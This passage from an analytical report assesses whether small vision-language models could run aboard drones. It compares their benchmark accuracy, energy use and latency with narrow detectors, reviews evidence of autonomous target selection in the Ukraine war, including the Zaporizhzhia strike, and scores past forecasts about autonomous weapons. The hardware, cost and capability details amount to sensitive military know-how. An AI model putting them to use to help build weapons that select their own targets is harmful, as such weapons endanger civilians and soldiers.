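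Reducing the number of image tokens can be worthwhile when a model gives one-word answers, such as a yes or no on each insulator. Zhan and colleagues call the benefits an illusion, because removing every image token would save at most 10% of the energy for their 1-billion-parameter model and 28% for their 3-billion-parameter one, but their conclusion applies to long descriptions.

Which computer uses less energy also depends on the length of the answer. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) reports results for the same VLM on a Raspberry Pi and a Jetson Orin Nano Super. A reply took 5.6 seconds and 78 joules on the Jetson's graphics processor, 9.7 seconds and 64 joules on the Pi with an AI accelerator chip, and 22.8 seconds and 212 joules on the Pi's ordinary processor. Per token, the Jetson used about 15% less energy for short replies, and the Pi with the accelerator used about a fifth less for longer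 ones. So hobby hardware can run a VLM about as energy-efficiently as NVIDIA's small module, but it takes almost twice as long to reply.

### Too big or too weak?

None of these timing tests shows how big a VLM has to be before its answers are good enough. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) put the VLM in the cloud for *CoDrone*, a navigation system they tested in a flight simulator, because they thought no VLM would both fit onboard and perform well enough. They wrote that a 7-billion-parameter VLM needs at least 20 GB of graphics memory, while most devices outside data centres have 8 to 16 GB, and that models with 1 to 3 billion parameters perform significantly worse.

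The memory part of the argument has weakened, because 4-bit quantisation shrinks such a model to 3.5 GB. Chen and colleagues gave no measurements for the other part, but it can now be checked against newer tests on drone photographs.

*Drone-PUR* (Wu, Cao et al., 2026) tested 22 general-purpose VLMs on about 18,000 multiple-choice questions about images taken from drones. The objects they were asked about are usually tiny, and 90% of the regions that annotators marked cover less than 1% of the image. Guessing would score 26.4%. The open-weight Qwen3-VL models scored 43.2% with 2 billion parameters, 51.2% with 4 billion, 52.7% with 8 billion and 57.7% with 235 billion. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which runs on Google's servers, scored 66.1%.

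Scores therefore rose more between 2 and 4 billion parameters than between 4 and 235 billion. Chen and colleagues look right about 2-billion-parameter models and too pessimistic about slightly larger ones. But Wu and colleagues tested their draft questions on eight VLMs with fewer than 3 billion parameters and discarded any question that more than five of them answered correctly. This left questions that very small models find hard, so the 2-billion score probably understates how well such a model would do on ordinary inspection photographs.

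The average also hides large differences between tasks. The "best server model" column below gives the highest score on each task among the six models that Wu and colleagues tested over the internet.

| Task | Guessing | 2 billion | 4 billion | Best server model | 4 billion, trained on drone images | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a marked object and its features | 25 | 65 | 78 | 94 | 95 | 98 |
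| Check whether a written condition is true of the picture | 50 | 70 | 81 | 84 | 83 | 92 |
| Find the object that matches a written description | 25 | 36 | 62 | 74 | 70 | 98 |
| Count objects | 25 | 27 | 26 | 39 | 59 | Not tested |
| Judge direction or relative position | 25 | 30 | 34 | 36 | 50 | 96 |

The test in the third row is closest to how someone would direct a VLM on a drone. A 4-billion-parameter model picks the right object out of four options 62% of the time, compared with 74% for the best server model and 98% for people. On the test in the last row, every general model scores close to chance, whatever its size, so a bigger computer on the drone would not help.

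Further training on drone images helped much more than using a larger model. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's overall score from 51.2% to 69.6%, above Gemini 3.5 Flash. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size needs about 2 GB for its parameters, so it would fit on a small module. The accuracy test for threshold 3 compares a small model with the best server-run model of December 2026, and this result is the strongest sign so far that the threshold could be within reach. It is not conclusive, because none of the server models that Wu and colleagues tested is the strongest of December 2026, and none received the same extra training. Speed is also an obstacle, since the 3-billion-parameter model that Zhan and colleagues timed took about 6 seconds to give a one-word answer about a small picture.

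### Small objects, counting and direction

Two other benchmarks gave broadly similar results. *MM-UAVBench* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) has 5,702 questions in 19 tasks. Humans answered 80.4% of a sample correctly. The best model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 55.4%, and models with 7 or 8 billion scored between 44% and 51%. *SpatialUAV* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests spatial skills such as matching objects between two drones' views. Humans scored 89.0, GPT-5.4 scored 56.7, and Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, scored 42.5. Random answers scored 14.4, and a 4-billion-parameter model built for spatial reasoning scored only 20.9.

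Small models can do well on some tasks. In the test by Dai and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model read road signs and markings correctly 80% of the time, slightly more often than the human testers (77%). The same model identified vehicles' directions correctly 27% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing and far below the 82% that people scored.

The human testers also found counting hard, scoring only 42% and 29% on the two counting tasks, where guessing gives 20%. The best models did slightly better than the testers. A low counting score may therefore be due as much to photographs in which the objects can't be counted as to a weak model.

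Tiny objects explain some of the low scores. Dai and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with the size of the object in the picture. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested seven much larger models on 601 questions about small details in big photographs. Sending each photograph as up to nine overlapping tiles, along with a shrunken overview, gave the Claude and Gemini models more detail and raised their accuracy by 11 to 14.5 percentage points.

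But size isn't the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues quadrupled the number of pixels for five models, and scores on two spatial tasks barely moved or fell. One 27-billion-parameter model dropped from 36.5 to 25.8 on matching regions between aerial and ground views. *GeoScope* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter VLM undercounted vehicles in crowded scenes. The undercounting began in more crowded scenes for drone photographs than for overhead images taken from higher up, where vehicles look smaller. Blurring the drone photographs until their vehicles showed as little detail as those in the overhead images did not account for the difference. Sharper images should therefore help a small model read a label or spot a crack, but may do little to help it count vehicles in a crowded car park or work out which way a lorry is heading.

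Sharper images also take longer to process on a drone. The 3-billion-parameter model took 18.7 seconds to process an 896 × 896 pixel image on the Orin NX. A 12-megapixel photograph contains about 15 tiles of that size, so processing all of it in full detail would take nearly five minutes. Vohra and Xu also tried having the model select part of the photograph and then giving it an enlarged view of that part. With the Gemini models, this matched or beat tiling while using about 40% as many image tokens. On a drone, a detector could select the region instead of the model.

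Zhang and colleagues found that the 27-billion-parameter model scored zero when it had to reply with the coordinates of a box around an object. They changed several tasks to multiple choice to test whether the models knew the answers but couldn't express them. Scores changed little, and some fell, so the main weakness is probably in working out where things are.

### Detectors on the same computers

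A narrow detector is the real competitor for most of these jobs. The table sets three detectors beside the VLM results.

| Job | Computer | Speed | Energy per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector finding fruit | Orin Nano Super | Not given | About 0.15 J |
| Detector finding vehicles | Orin NX 16 GB | Up to 93.5 images per second | From 0.23 J |
| Detector finding small objects in drone photographs | Orin Nano | 24.3 images per second | About 0.47 J |
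| SmolVLM answering an inspection question | Probably Orin NX 16 GB | 2.76 s per answer | 26 J |
| 1-billion-parameter VLM, one-word answer | Orin NX | 1.9 s per answer | 28 J |
| Same VLM, full description | Orin NX | 20 s per answer | 291 J |

The fruit figure is from *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026), and the vehicle figures are from *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026). The vehicle study calculated energy per frame by dividing the board's power limit by the frame rate, so the true figure may be lower. The third row is from *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026), which gives a peak power of 11.4 watts. Dividing that by the frame rate gives 0.47 joules per frame, which is also an upper estimate.

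One SmolVLM answer uses as much energy as about 110 runs of the most efficient vehicle detector. The time difference matters much more, because the detector could check more than 250 frames while SmolVLM answers one question.

Accuracy is harder to compare because detectors and VLMs are tested differently. Detector studies usually report mAP50, a score that rewards finding every object without false alarms and counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices* (2026) reports close to 80% for the best detectors on three Jetson modules. Most models took 25 to 80 milliseconds per image on the Orin Nano and 10 to 20 on the AGX Orin. A VLM that picks the right answer out of four 80% of the time is doing an easier task, because it doesn't have to find every object in the image and draw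 a box around it.

The closest thing to a direct test favours detectors. Zhan and Yuan (2026), in *UAVBench and UAVIT-1M*, tested 11 VLMs on drone images and found that the models could not do the harder tasks, including detecting objects and estimating the drone's altitude. Some objects in the images are only 10 pixels across. For objects that a developer can list in advance and collect pictures of, a detector is faster and cheaper, and probably more accurate.

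### What the laboratory leaves out

The timing tests leave out wind, vibration and heat, as well as delays that a real flight adds. Williams and colleagues note that their 50-millisecond figure excludes camera exposure, image transfer, the flight controller's schedule and the aircraft's response time. The fruit-detection study loaded its images into memory beforehand. Real delays will be longer, though the extra milliseconds won't matter much for a VLM that needs several seconds.

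Weather and motion blur are a more serious gap, though the benchmarks partly cover them. Zhan and Yuan used collections that include rain, fog, night and motion blur, and Dai and colleagues used images that vary in weather and time of day. An average over all conditions can still hide a sharp drop in one of them, so a buyer who needs a drone to inspect a line after a storm would want a separate score for wet, dark photographs.

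The benchmarks include many objects that are small or partly hidden behind something else, but no task involves objects that someone has tried to hide. Civilian tests have little reason to include camouflage, because the objects in them, such as cracked insulators, aren't disguised. Their results therefore overstate how well the models would perform in war.

How a model responds when it can't make something out matters as much as how often it can. Vohra and Xu included an option in every question for saying that the image lacked enough detail. When the detail was lost, the Claude and Gemini models chose that option about half the time. Gemini gave a confident wrong answer in 43–48% of all the cases with lost detail, compared with 5–9% for Claude. These are large models that run on servers. Nobody has run the same test on a model small enough for a drone, where the operator may have no way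 to check the answer.

Unfamiliar scenes are probably the biggest unknown. Wu and colleagues did not use frames from the same video for both training and testing, but the training and test pictures came from the same collections, so the 69.6% could be lower in a landscape or country that those collections don't cover. The results from Zhang and colleagues add to this worry because specialized skills did not carry over to the view from a drone. Nine models built for spatial reasoning, mostly with other kinds of images in mind, scored between 21 and 30, well below the 42.5 of the general 9-billion-parameter model.

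Laboratory tests may also underestimate these models, because most benchmark questions offer one picture and one attempt, whereas an inspection drone can fly closer and take another photograph. Flying closer should help, since accuracy tends to rise with the object's size in the image. Adding a second viewpoint may not help, because when Dai and colleagues gave ten models an aerial and a ground view of the same scene, seven did worse than with the better view alone.

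## What weapons already in use show

The war in Ukraine offers some evidence of what armies will pay for and how fast a new capability spreads, which laboratory tests can't show. Russia and Ukraine have used software-guided drones there since about 2023. Most of the figures come from manufacturers, officials and officers who have a stake in them, and nobody can check them by repeating a strike under the same conditions.

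### The price of guidance

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through a live video feed. Carnegie AI Safety's range of $150 to $620 is for a terminal-guidance module made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. Other reports give much lower prices for the company's modules. CSIS put them at $50 to $100 in 2025, and the trade publication DroneXL (2026) put them at around $70 in October 2025.

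The prices of complete drones fit the lower module prices better. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* gives a price of 18,500 hryvnias, roughly $410 to $450, for an FPV drone with the module included. A $620 module would cost more than that whole drone. Razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* gives a price of 48,000 hryvnias for a night-flying model and says guidance adds 10%, or about $100. The higher range might cover special versions or single units at retail prices.

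A $50 module adds 10% to the price of a drone that costs about $500, a $150 module adds 30%, and a $620 module more than doubles the price. Ukraine is buying modules at most of these prices, so the illustrative test for threshold 3, which allows only a tenth of the drone's price, is probably too strict for armies. But these modules run much simpler software than a VLM, and the Orin Nano, at $399, costs almost as much as a complete drone with guidance.

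### Hit rates

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, in this case terminal guidance software, raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The figures come from interviews, and several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on them. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* repeated the figures in 2026 but took them from CSIS, so it is not independent evidence.

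The size of the gain is quite uncertain. CSIS summarises it as three to four times, although its ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times. It also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without the software, so for them the gain would be only 1.4 to 2.7 times. "Success" means striking within a reasonable radius of the target, not hitting a particular point on it. The rate also depends on which launches are counted. A drone that loses its link before the pilot sees a target cannot use the software, and leaving out such launches would make the software look better.

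The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine-vision drones for almost two years and called the technology "raw". The manufacturer said it worked "mediocrely" on front-line drones and had trouble with moving targets. The manufacturer also said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, while CSIS reports an average recognition range of 1 km in combat. Differences in cameras, weather and type of target might explain part of the gap, as might exaggeration by sellers.

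The institute also describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Failures like this probably seldom become public, because armies and manufacturers have good reasons to publicize successful strikes and a drone that crashes in an empty field may leave no record. Public hit rates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

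Demand for autonomous targeting is easy to understand. CSIS reports that one or two guided drones can often do what used to take eight or nine, and that operators learn the software in 30 minutes to a day. Even if the true gain were half as large as reported, a $100 module would still pay for itself.

### How many units

Orders have grown since Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024. Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones* reports that Auterion, a US-German software company, planned to deliver 33,000 modules within a year under a Pentagon contract ten times the size of its previous one. That figure is the chief executive's delivery target and doesn't show how many modules are in use. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s The Fourth Law Secures Investment From Axon to Scale Drone AI* reports that more than 50 Ukrainian military units use The Fourth Law's software.

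DroneXL describes this kind of guidance as standard practice across Ukraine's FPV fleet by October 2025, but the published orders seem too small for most drones to have it. Ukrainian companies made more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, so guidance on most of a fleet that size would mean at least several hundred thousand guided drones. "Standard" probably means that most units can get guided drones, not that most drones have guidance.

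Money doesn't seem to be limiting the number of guided drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Ukraine signed drone contracts worth twice as much as those it had signed a year earlier. A tenth of the 333 billion would buy about 1.8 million drones at 18,500 hryvnias each. But the total covers drones of every kind, so it doesn't show how many are guided.

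According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia began using machine vision on its Lancet-3 drones in mid to late 2023, and Ukraine demonstrated its own version in March 2024. If DroneXL is right about October 2025, Ukraine went from demonstrating terminal guidance to using it routinely in about 19 months. Ukraine had an urgent need and an industry already building drones by the million, so a country at peace would probably take longer.

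Terminal guidance might have spread even faster without a simpler alternative. The institute reports that both armies turned to fibre-optic drones, which resist jamming, while the guidance software was still immature. Forecasts of VLMs on drones should allow for the same kind of delay, because buyers want drones that work under jamming and care much less about how they do it.

None of these purchases counts towards threshold 4 if it covers only weapons that choose their own targets. An interceptor drone that Ukraine tested in combat in 2026 would not count either. Ukraine's defence minister said the drone automated 95% of the interception, but the operator still selected which incoming drone to attack, according to Hromadske's *Ukraine successfully tested an autonomous drone interceptor for Shaheds*.

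### Claims that software chose the target

Five assessments between 2021 and 2026 are relevant to whether anyone has used a drone that selects its own targets. They rely on very different kinds of evidence.

In 2021, a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that forces allied with the government had used weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon that could attack without a data link to its operator, but it did not establish whether operators had used that mode in the attacks. The manufacturer disputed that the drones had acted on their own. A person may still have chosen the targets, so the case is weak evidence for threshold 1.

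CSIS concluded in 2025 that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine. AI helped with single functions, such as recognising objects in footage or flying the last stretch to the target, while people decided whether to strike. The conclusion rests on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who had first-hand knowledge but also reasons not to mention weapons operating without human control. For instance, officials refused to comment on the technology in Ukraine's long-range drones.

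CSIS also defined autonomy strictly, as reaching a goal with little supervision in "complex and unpredictable environments". A drone that flies to a given place and attacks the first object it finds that is on its list would probably not meet that definition, but it could meet the UN wording, which requires only that the system can identify, select and engage a target. Some of the disagreement between CSIS and later reports is therefore about the definition.

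In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War concluded from public statements, press reports and combat footage that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones "at scale". But its report also describes a Russian drone, then in testing, that reportedly selected targets without an operator's approval. A Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert had observed a group of these drones, and Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day.

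At that rate, Russia would launch roughly 11,000 to 18,000 a year, more than the number of AI-enhanced drones Ukraine bought in 2024. That would probably be too many for a small trial, but the drones probably did not all choose their own targets. They resemble Russia's V2U as described. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), Russia had been testing self-targeting on the V2U for several months before May 2026, and on some flights a person had already picked the objective. If those dates are right, many of the 2025 flights were probably closer to terminal guidance.

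In an interview published on 10 June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a "Terminator mode" test (Oxford Internet Institute, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026). He said that around the middle of 2024, Ukrainian forces had sent ten drones to the front, set to attack whatever they found in a given area. The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. People later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck" (Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, 2026).

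The claim therefore rests on one person's word and a later inspection. The inspection could show damage but could hardly prove its cause, because the site was near Chasiv Yar, where many other weapons were in use. A company that sells drones also benefits from reports that they are deadly. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treats the event as unconfirmed.

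There are reasons to take the claim seriously, though. Ukraine bans fully autonomous final targeting of people, so the admission could cause trouble for Kokhanovskyy. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that he also said the company had not repeated the trial, which would be an odd detail to include in a sales pitch. But officials at the same press event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies, so he may have disclosed the trial partly to argue for changing them.

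Even if the account is accurate, the task was easy for the software. Like a landmine, and unlike software that can interpret a scene, a drone that attacks everything it finds in an area doesn't have to distinguish soldiers from civilians, or soldiers who are fighting from those who are surrendering.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The strongest public evidence comes from a Russian attack on 6 July 2026 on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 km from the front. A drone hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. On 24 August, The New York Times reported that Ukrainian investigators had concluded the drone's own software chose its final target.

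Ukrainian officials say Russia had been testing AI-guided versions of the cheap, mass-produced Molniya drone around Zaporizhzhia since May. On 3 July Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported that Russia had begun to use an autonomous version en masse there (Костенко, 2026, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*). Later accounts call the system experimental, and nobody has published a count that would show which description is closer. DroneXL, citing CNN, reports 54 Russian drone strikes on petrol stations in the city in the 24 days to 27 July, but not how many of those drones chose their own targets.

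Meduza's *NYT*, a summary of the newspaper's investigation, lists the evidence:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
- Investigators found small NVIDIA computers inside the drones.
- The data on the computer had no encryption, so experts could view the stored images of terrain and the code that listed which kinds of objects to attack.

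The four points differ a lot in strength. As DroneXL points out, a drone without an antenna might be flying to fixed coordinates, which autopilots have done for decades. The computer is harder to explain that way, but it could have been there only for navigation. The list of objects is the strongest evidence, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates has no use for one.

Almost all of this evidence comes from officials of a country under attack, and the news reports largely retell a single newspaper investigation. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, according to Meduza. Someone outside Ukraine has confirmed one part. NVIDIA looked at photographs and agreed that they showed its Jetson Orin module, as The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused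 by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports. (NVIDIA denies selling the modules in Russia, where buyers can get them from resellers.)

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. No expert appears to have publicly disputed the finding, but some outlets word it more cautiously. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) presents it as what experts believe.

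#### Which choice counts

Even if every detail is right, whether software chose the target depends on what counts as the target. Operators sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, and near it software was supposed to pick an object to hit, most likely a propane tank. If the target was the tank, the software chose it, but if it was the station, a person chose it before launch and the software only decided where to strike it, which resembles terminal guidance.

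The definitions don't all settle whether the drone is autonomous. Under the ICRC's definition it is, because sensor readings trigger the use of force with no further human step. Under the Pentagon's 2023 text, an operator can select one specific group of targets, and someone could argue that the tanks at one named petrol station are such a group. Investigators can recover the list of objects from a computer, but not what the operator had in mind or how many objects at the site would have matched the list.

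The drone also never reached its intended target. The three people died because it failed to get round the building and exploded early. Nothing in the reports suggests that the software recognised or selected them. The strike is therefore good evidence that Russia let software pick an object during an attack on a city, but poor evidence of how well the software could do it.

#### Whether threshold 1 has fallen

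The Zaporizhzhia drone probably meets two of the three conditions in the illustrative test for threshold 1. It had no link through which an operator could confirm anything, and Meduza puts the price of the computer at a few hundred dollars. It doesn't meet the third condition, two independent investigations, because the newspaper relied on the Ukrainian investigators' findings. The evidence from the 2024 test is one manufacturer's account, which isn't an investigation, and the price of the computers used isn't public.

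On a strict reading, then, the test isn't met, but it seems very likely that at least one army has crossed the threshold in practice. According to Meduza, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, though no deaths from those attacks had been reported by late August. With two armies running such trials in the same war, it's unlikely that both cases are false alarms.

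A system that crosses the threshold in a trial is still far from routine use. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, thinks the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes in order to fix them. DroneXL also reports that Ukraine deliberately leaves target selection on its long-range drones to people, because those drones spend hours over civilian areas. The main limit on autonomous targeting by those drones is a policy, which a government can change much faster than it can improve software.

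### Detectors, not vision-language models

The evidence from Zaporizhzhia suggests that the drone used a narrow detector. Investigators found a list of the object types its software could recognise, and a VLM would not need such a list. According to DroneXL, Vadym Kushnikov, an expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, similarly said that the makers programmed the drone in advance and used simulations to teach it which objects to look for. Less is public about the software in the 2024 test, but a drone that attacks everything it finds has no obvious need for a model that answers questions.

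Ukrainian developers have reason to prefer small models. CSIS reports that a defence ministry team that analyses drone footage got much better accuracy from several small, specialised models than from one comprehensive model. The comparison probably didn't involve a modern VLM, so it doesn't show that a detector would beat one, but it helps explain why the companies kept using detectors. Detectors need constant retraining because each side keeps changing its decoys and camouflage. A model that could cope with unfamiliar objects without retraining would therefore be attractive, if it worked.

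These accounts of the war describe no language model aboard a drone. The documented uses of language software are on the ground, where Ukrainian analysts use it to sort intercepted messages and reports from civilians. Carnegie AI Safety treats language models aboard drones as a future step. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one, because trials can stay secret for a long time:

| Event | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
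|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2 drones in Libya | 2020 | 2021 | About a year |
| Ukrainian "Terminator mode" test | Mid-2024 | June 2026 | About two years |
| First AI-guided Molniya flights | May 2026 | July 2026 | One to two months |
| Finding that software chose the target in Zaporizhzhia | July 2026 | August 2026 | Seven weeks |

Four cases are too few for a reliable average, but it makes sense that disclosure takes longer when it depends on the side running the trial. The side under attack has the wreckage and good reason to publish what it finds, while the side running the trial has little reason to disclose it. The longest delay was for a test that a Ukrainian company disclosed about its own drones. A language-model trial held in 2026 might not become public until 2028, especially if the enemy recovered none of the drones.

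Wreckage may also become less informative as more developers encrypt their software. Investigators could read the software in Zaporizhzhia because it was unencrypted, but Ukrainian developers already encrypt theirs, according to CSIS. With encrypted software, investigators could identify the computer but not whether it ran a detector or a VLM, or whether a person or the software made the final choice of target.

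A convincing report of a language model running on a drone would therefore have to identify the model or at least its size, show that the drone had no link to a server, and include an account from an observer who wasn't selling the product. A company's claim that its drone is "AI-powered" would not be enough.

The war offers one indirect sign about VLMs. Investigators found modules from the Jetson Orin family in the Russian drones, and researchers have run small VLMs on boards from that family, so some mass-produced weapons already carry a computer of roughly the right class. For those drones, the price of the module is no longer an obstacle to threshold 2. The slow replies and poor accuracy measured in laboratory tests are still obstacles, and a buyer with a working detector may not want a VLM at all.

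## Published forecasts and how to derive a date

Researchers, campaigners and officials have been forecasting autonomous weapons for more than a decade, long enough to check some of their predictions. Nearly all the forecasts are about weapons that choose their own targets (threshold 1), and hardly any are about VLMs. They are still worth scoring, because a forecast about VLMs could go wrong in the same ways.

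### The 2015 letter and its rivals

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which now has more than 34,000 signatures. They wrote that deploying such weapons was, in practice if not legally, "feasible within years, not decades".

The letter's prediction seems to have been right. The Ukrainian "Terminator mode" test, if the manufacturer's account is true, came nine years after the letter, and the Zaporizhzhia strike eleven years after. But the prediction was hard to get wrong, since a first use as late as 2034 would arguably still have counted as "years, not decades".

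The signatories also predicted that autonomous weapons would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every significant military power to mass-produce, and that terrorists and warlords would eventually get them on the black market. They gave no date, and it hasn't happened yet. The reported cases so far involve armies or forces allied with a government.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, helped launch the letter after briefing diplomats at the UN. Russell (2022) recalls that other people's forecasts differed widely at the time. The table gives scores for those forecasts, the letter, and a remark that the Russian ambassador made to Russell in November 2017.

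| Forecast | Implied date | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch and 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners: possible "within 20 to 30 years" | 2035–2045 | Much too late |
| Russell's robotics colleagues: "18 months, tops" | Early 2017 | No known weapon by then |
| UK Ministry of Defence: some autonomy "probably achievable now" | 2015 | Right, for simple cases |
| Open letter: years, not decades | Before about 2035 | Right |
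| Russian ambassador: not for "another 25 or 30 years" | 2042–2047 | Wrong about drones that pick targets, open for the tiny drones he was shown |

The 18-month estimate was probably of how long a capable team would need, not a prediction that any team would try. Russell gave a similar estimate in an interview with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, telling Crowder (2017) that the technology was "already essentially feasible" and that a wartime crash programme would take less than two years to turn it into a mass-produced miniature weapon. To derive a date from estimates like these, a forecaster also has to guess when someone will have a reason to start.

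In Ukraine the reason came with Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and the reported test followed a little over two years later. That interval is close to Russell's figure, although the drones in the test had a much simpler job than the one Russell described. This suggests that a forecast for VLMs should also separate when the hardware and models will be good enough from when an army will want them badly enough to do the work.

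### The argument over "Slaughterbots"

Russell made his 2017 remarks during a public argument over "Slaughterbots", a short film he made with funding from the Future of Life Institute. In the film, a company sells tiny drones that recognise faces, and unknown attackers then use them in massacres. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons policy, called the film "very much science fiction" in an article. His think tank, the Center for a New American Security, summarises the article in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017).

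Scharre accepted that someone could build such a drone. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes his list of assumptions he thought were wrong: that governments would mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments couldn't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. It also quotes him as writing that the technology for crude autonomous weapons was "already too ubiquitous to stop". In his February 2018 reply to Russell's group, Scharre described people who agree on what is technically feasible but disagree about how institutions will react.

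The disagreement was therefore mostly about threshold 4. In a later interview with Breaking Defense, Russell said that the technology for a working prototype already existed and that mass production was the remaining barrier. He wanted a treaty to keep factories from making such weapons openly. Scharre expected defences to improve as the threat grew, because more people would have a reason to invest in them.

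Events so far have partly supported both views. Nobody has documented a government mass-producing the drones in the film. Russell told Crowder that he knew of no effective countermeasures, but Scharre seems closer to right on this point, since jamming stops a large share of ordinary drones in Ukraine. However, jamming also gave both armies a reason to buy onboard guidance, the technology that worried Russell.

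In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) also made a forecast that events could contradict. He expected non-state groups to launch more drone attacks, on a larger scale and with greater autonomy, and eventually to use cooperative swarms. He had in mind cases such as the 13 homemade drones launched at a Russian air base in Syria. He thought such groups were unlikely to reach a scale that could reasonably be called "weapons of mass destruction", and this prediction still holds. The prediction of greater autonomy is hard to score because he gave no date and the best-documented cases of drones choosing their own targets involve armies.

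Russell's only dated forecast still open is from December 2017, when he put the odds of a ban within ten years at less than even. With a year left and no mandate for treaty talks, it is almost certain that there will be no ban by December 2027, the outcome he thought more likely.

### What forecasting platforms ask

There seems to be no published survey that asks experts when VLMs will run on weapons. Forecasting platforms have a few related questions, but these have so few participants that one or two people could move the result.

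The best-defined date comes from a question that Metaculus, a forecasting site, opened in 2025 about when a G-20 country will field fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its 17 forecasters gave a median of May 2031, with half of the probability between April 2029 and July 2037. Russia is a G-20 member, so if the Ukrainian investigators are right about Zaporizhzhia, the event could count as having already happened under a loose reading of "field". The median is plausible only if "field" means more than a trial, so the definition of that word can change the date by five years or more.

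According to Founders Pledge, a charity adviser, another Metaculus question asked whether an autonomous assassination would occur by 2025 and resolved "no" in January 2025. Founders Pledge had cited the question in a report. Forecasters put an 80% chance on "slaughterbots" killing at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035, a figure listed beside Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021). This forecast doesn't contradict Scharre, because an attack could kill 50 people and still fall far short of mass destruction.

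The closest match to the question about VLMs is *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?* on Manifold, a play-money betting site. It requires credible reporting that a model such as a VLM chose a human target and carried out the strike without a person giving the final command. Five traders put the chance at 11%. That forecast depends on news coverage as much as on the event, since the Ukrainian test took about two years to become public and a strike might not be reported before the question closes at the end of 2026.

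To count in Manifold's *Will a fully autonomous military drone cost less than $1000 by 2028?*, a drone must work without outside communication and hit people or vehicles more than 10% of the time in real combat, with radio jamming as the only countermeasure. But the rules allow a person to pick the target beforehand and accept very simple target recognition. A "yes" would therefore show that guidance is cheap, but not that software had chosen a target, let alone understood a scene.

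A third Manifold market, on whether autonomous swarms will have killed more than 1,000 soldiers by the time the war in Ukraine ends, stood at 42% in an undated reading. Its definition of a swarm is lenient, since five drones acting together qualify, but 1,000 deaths is a high threshold, and the outcome depends heavily on how long the war lasts.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked whether the US military will acknowledge within a year that it used an autonomous drone to identify and kill a person. The answer depends on what the Pentagon chooses to admit, so it is of little use for dating the technology.

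### Does cheap autonomous targeting need better AI?

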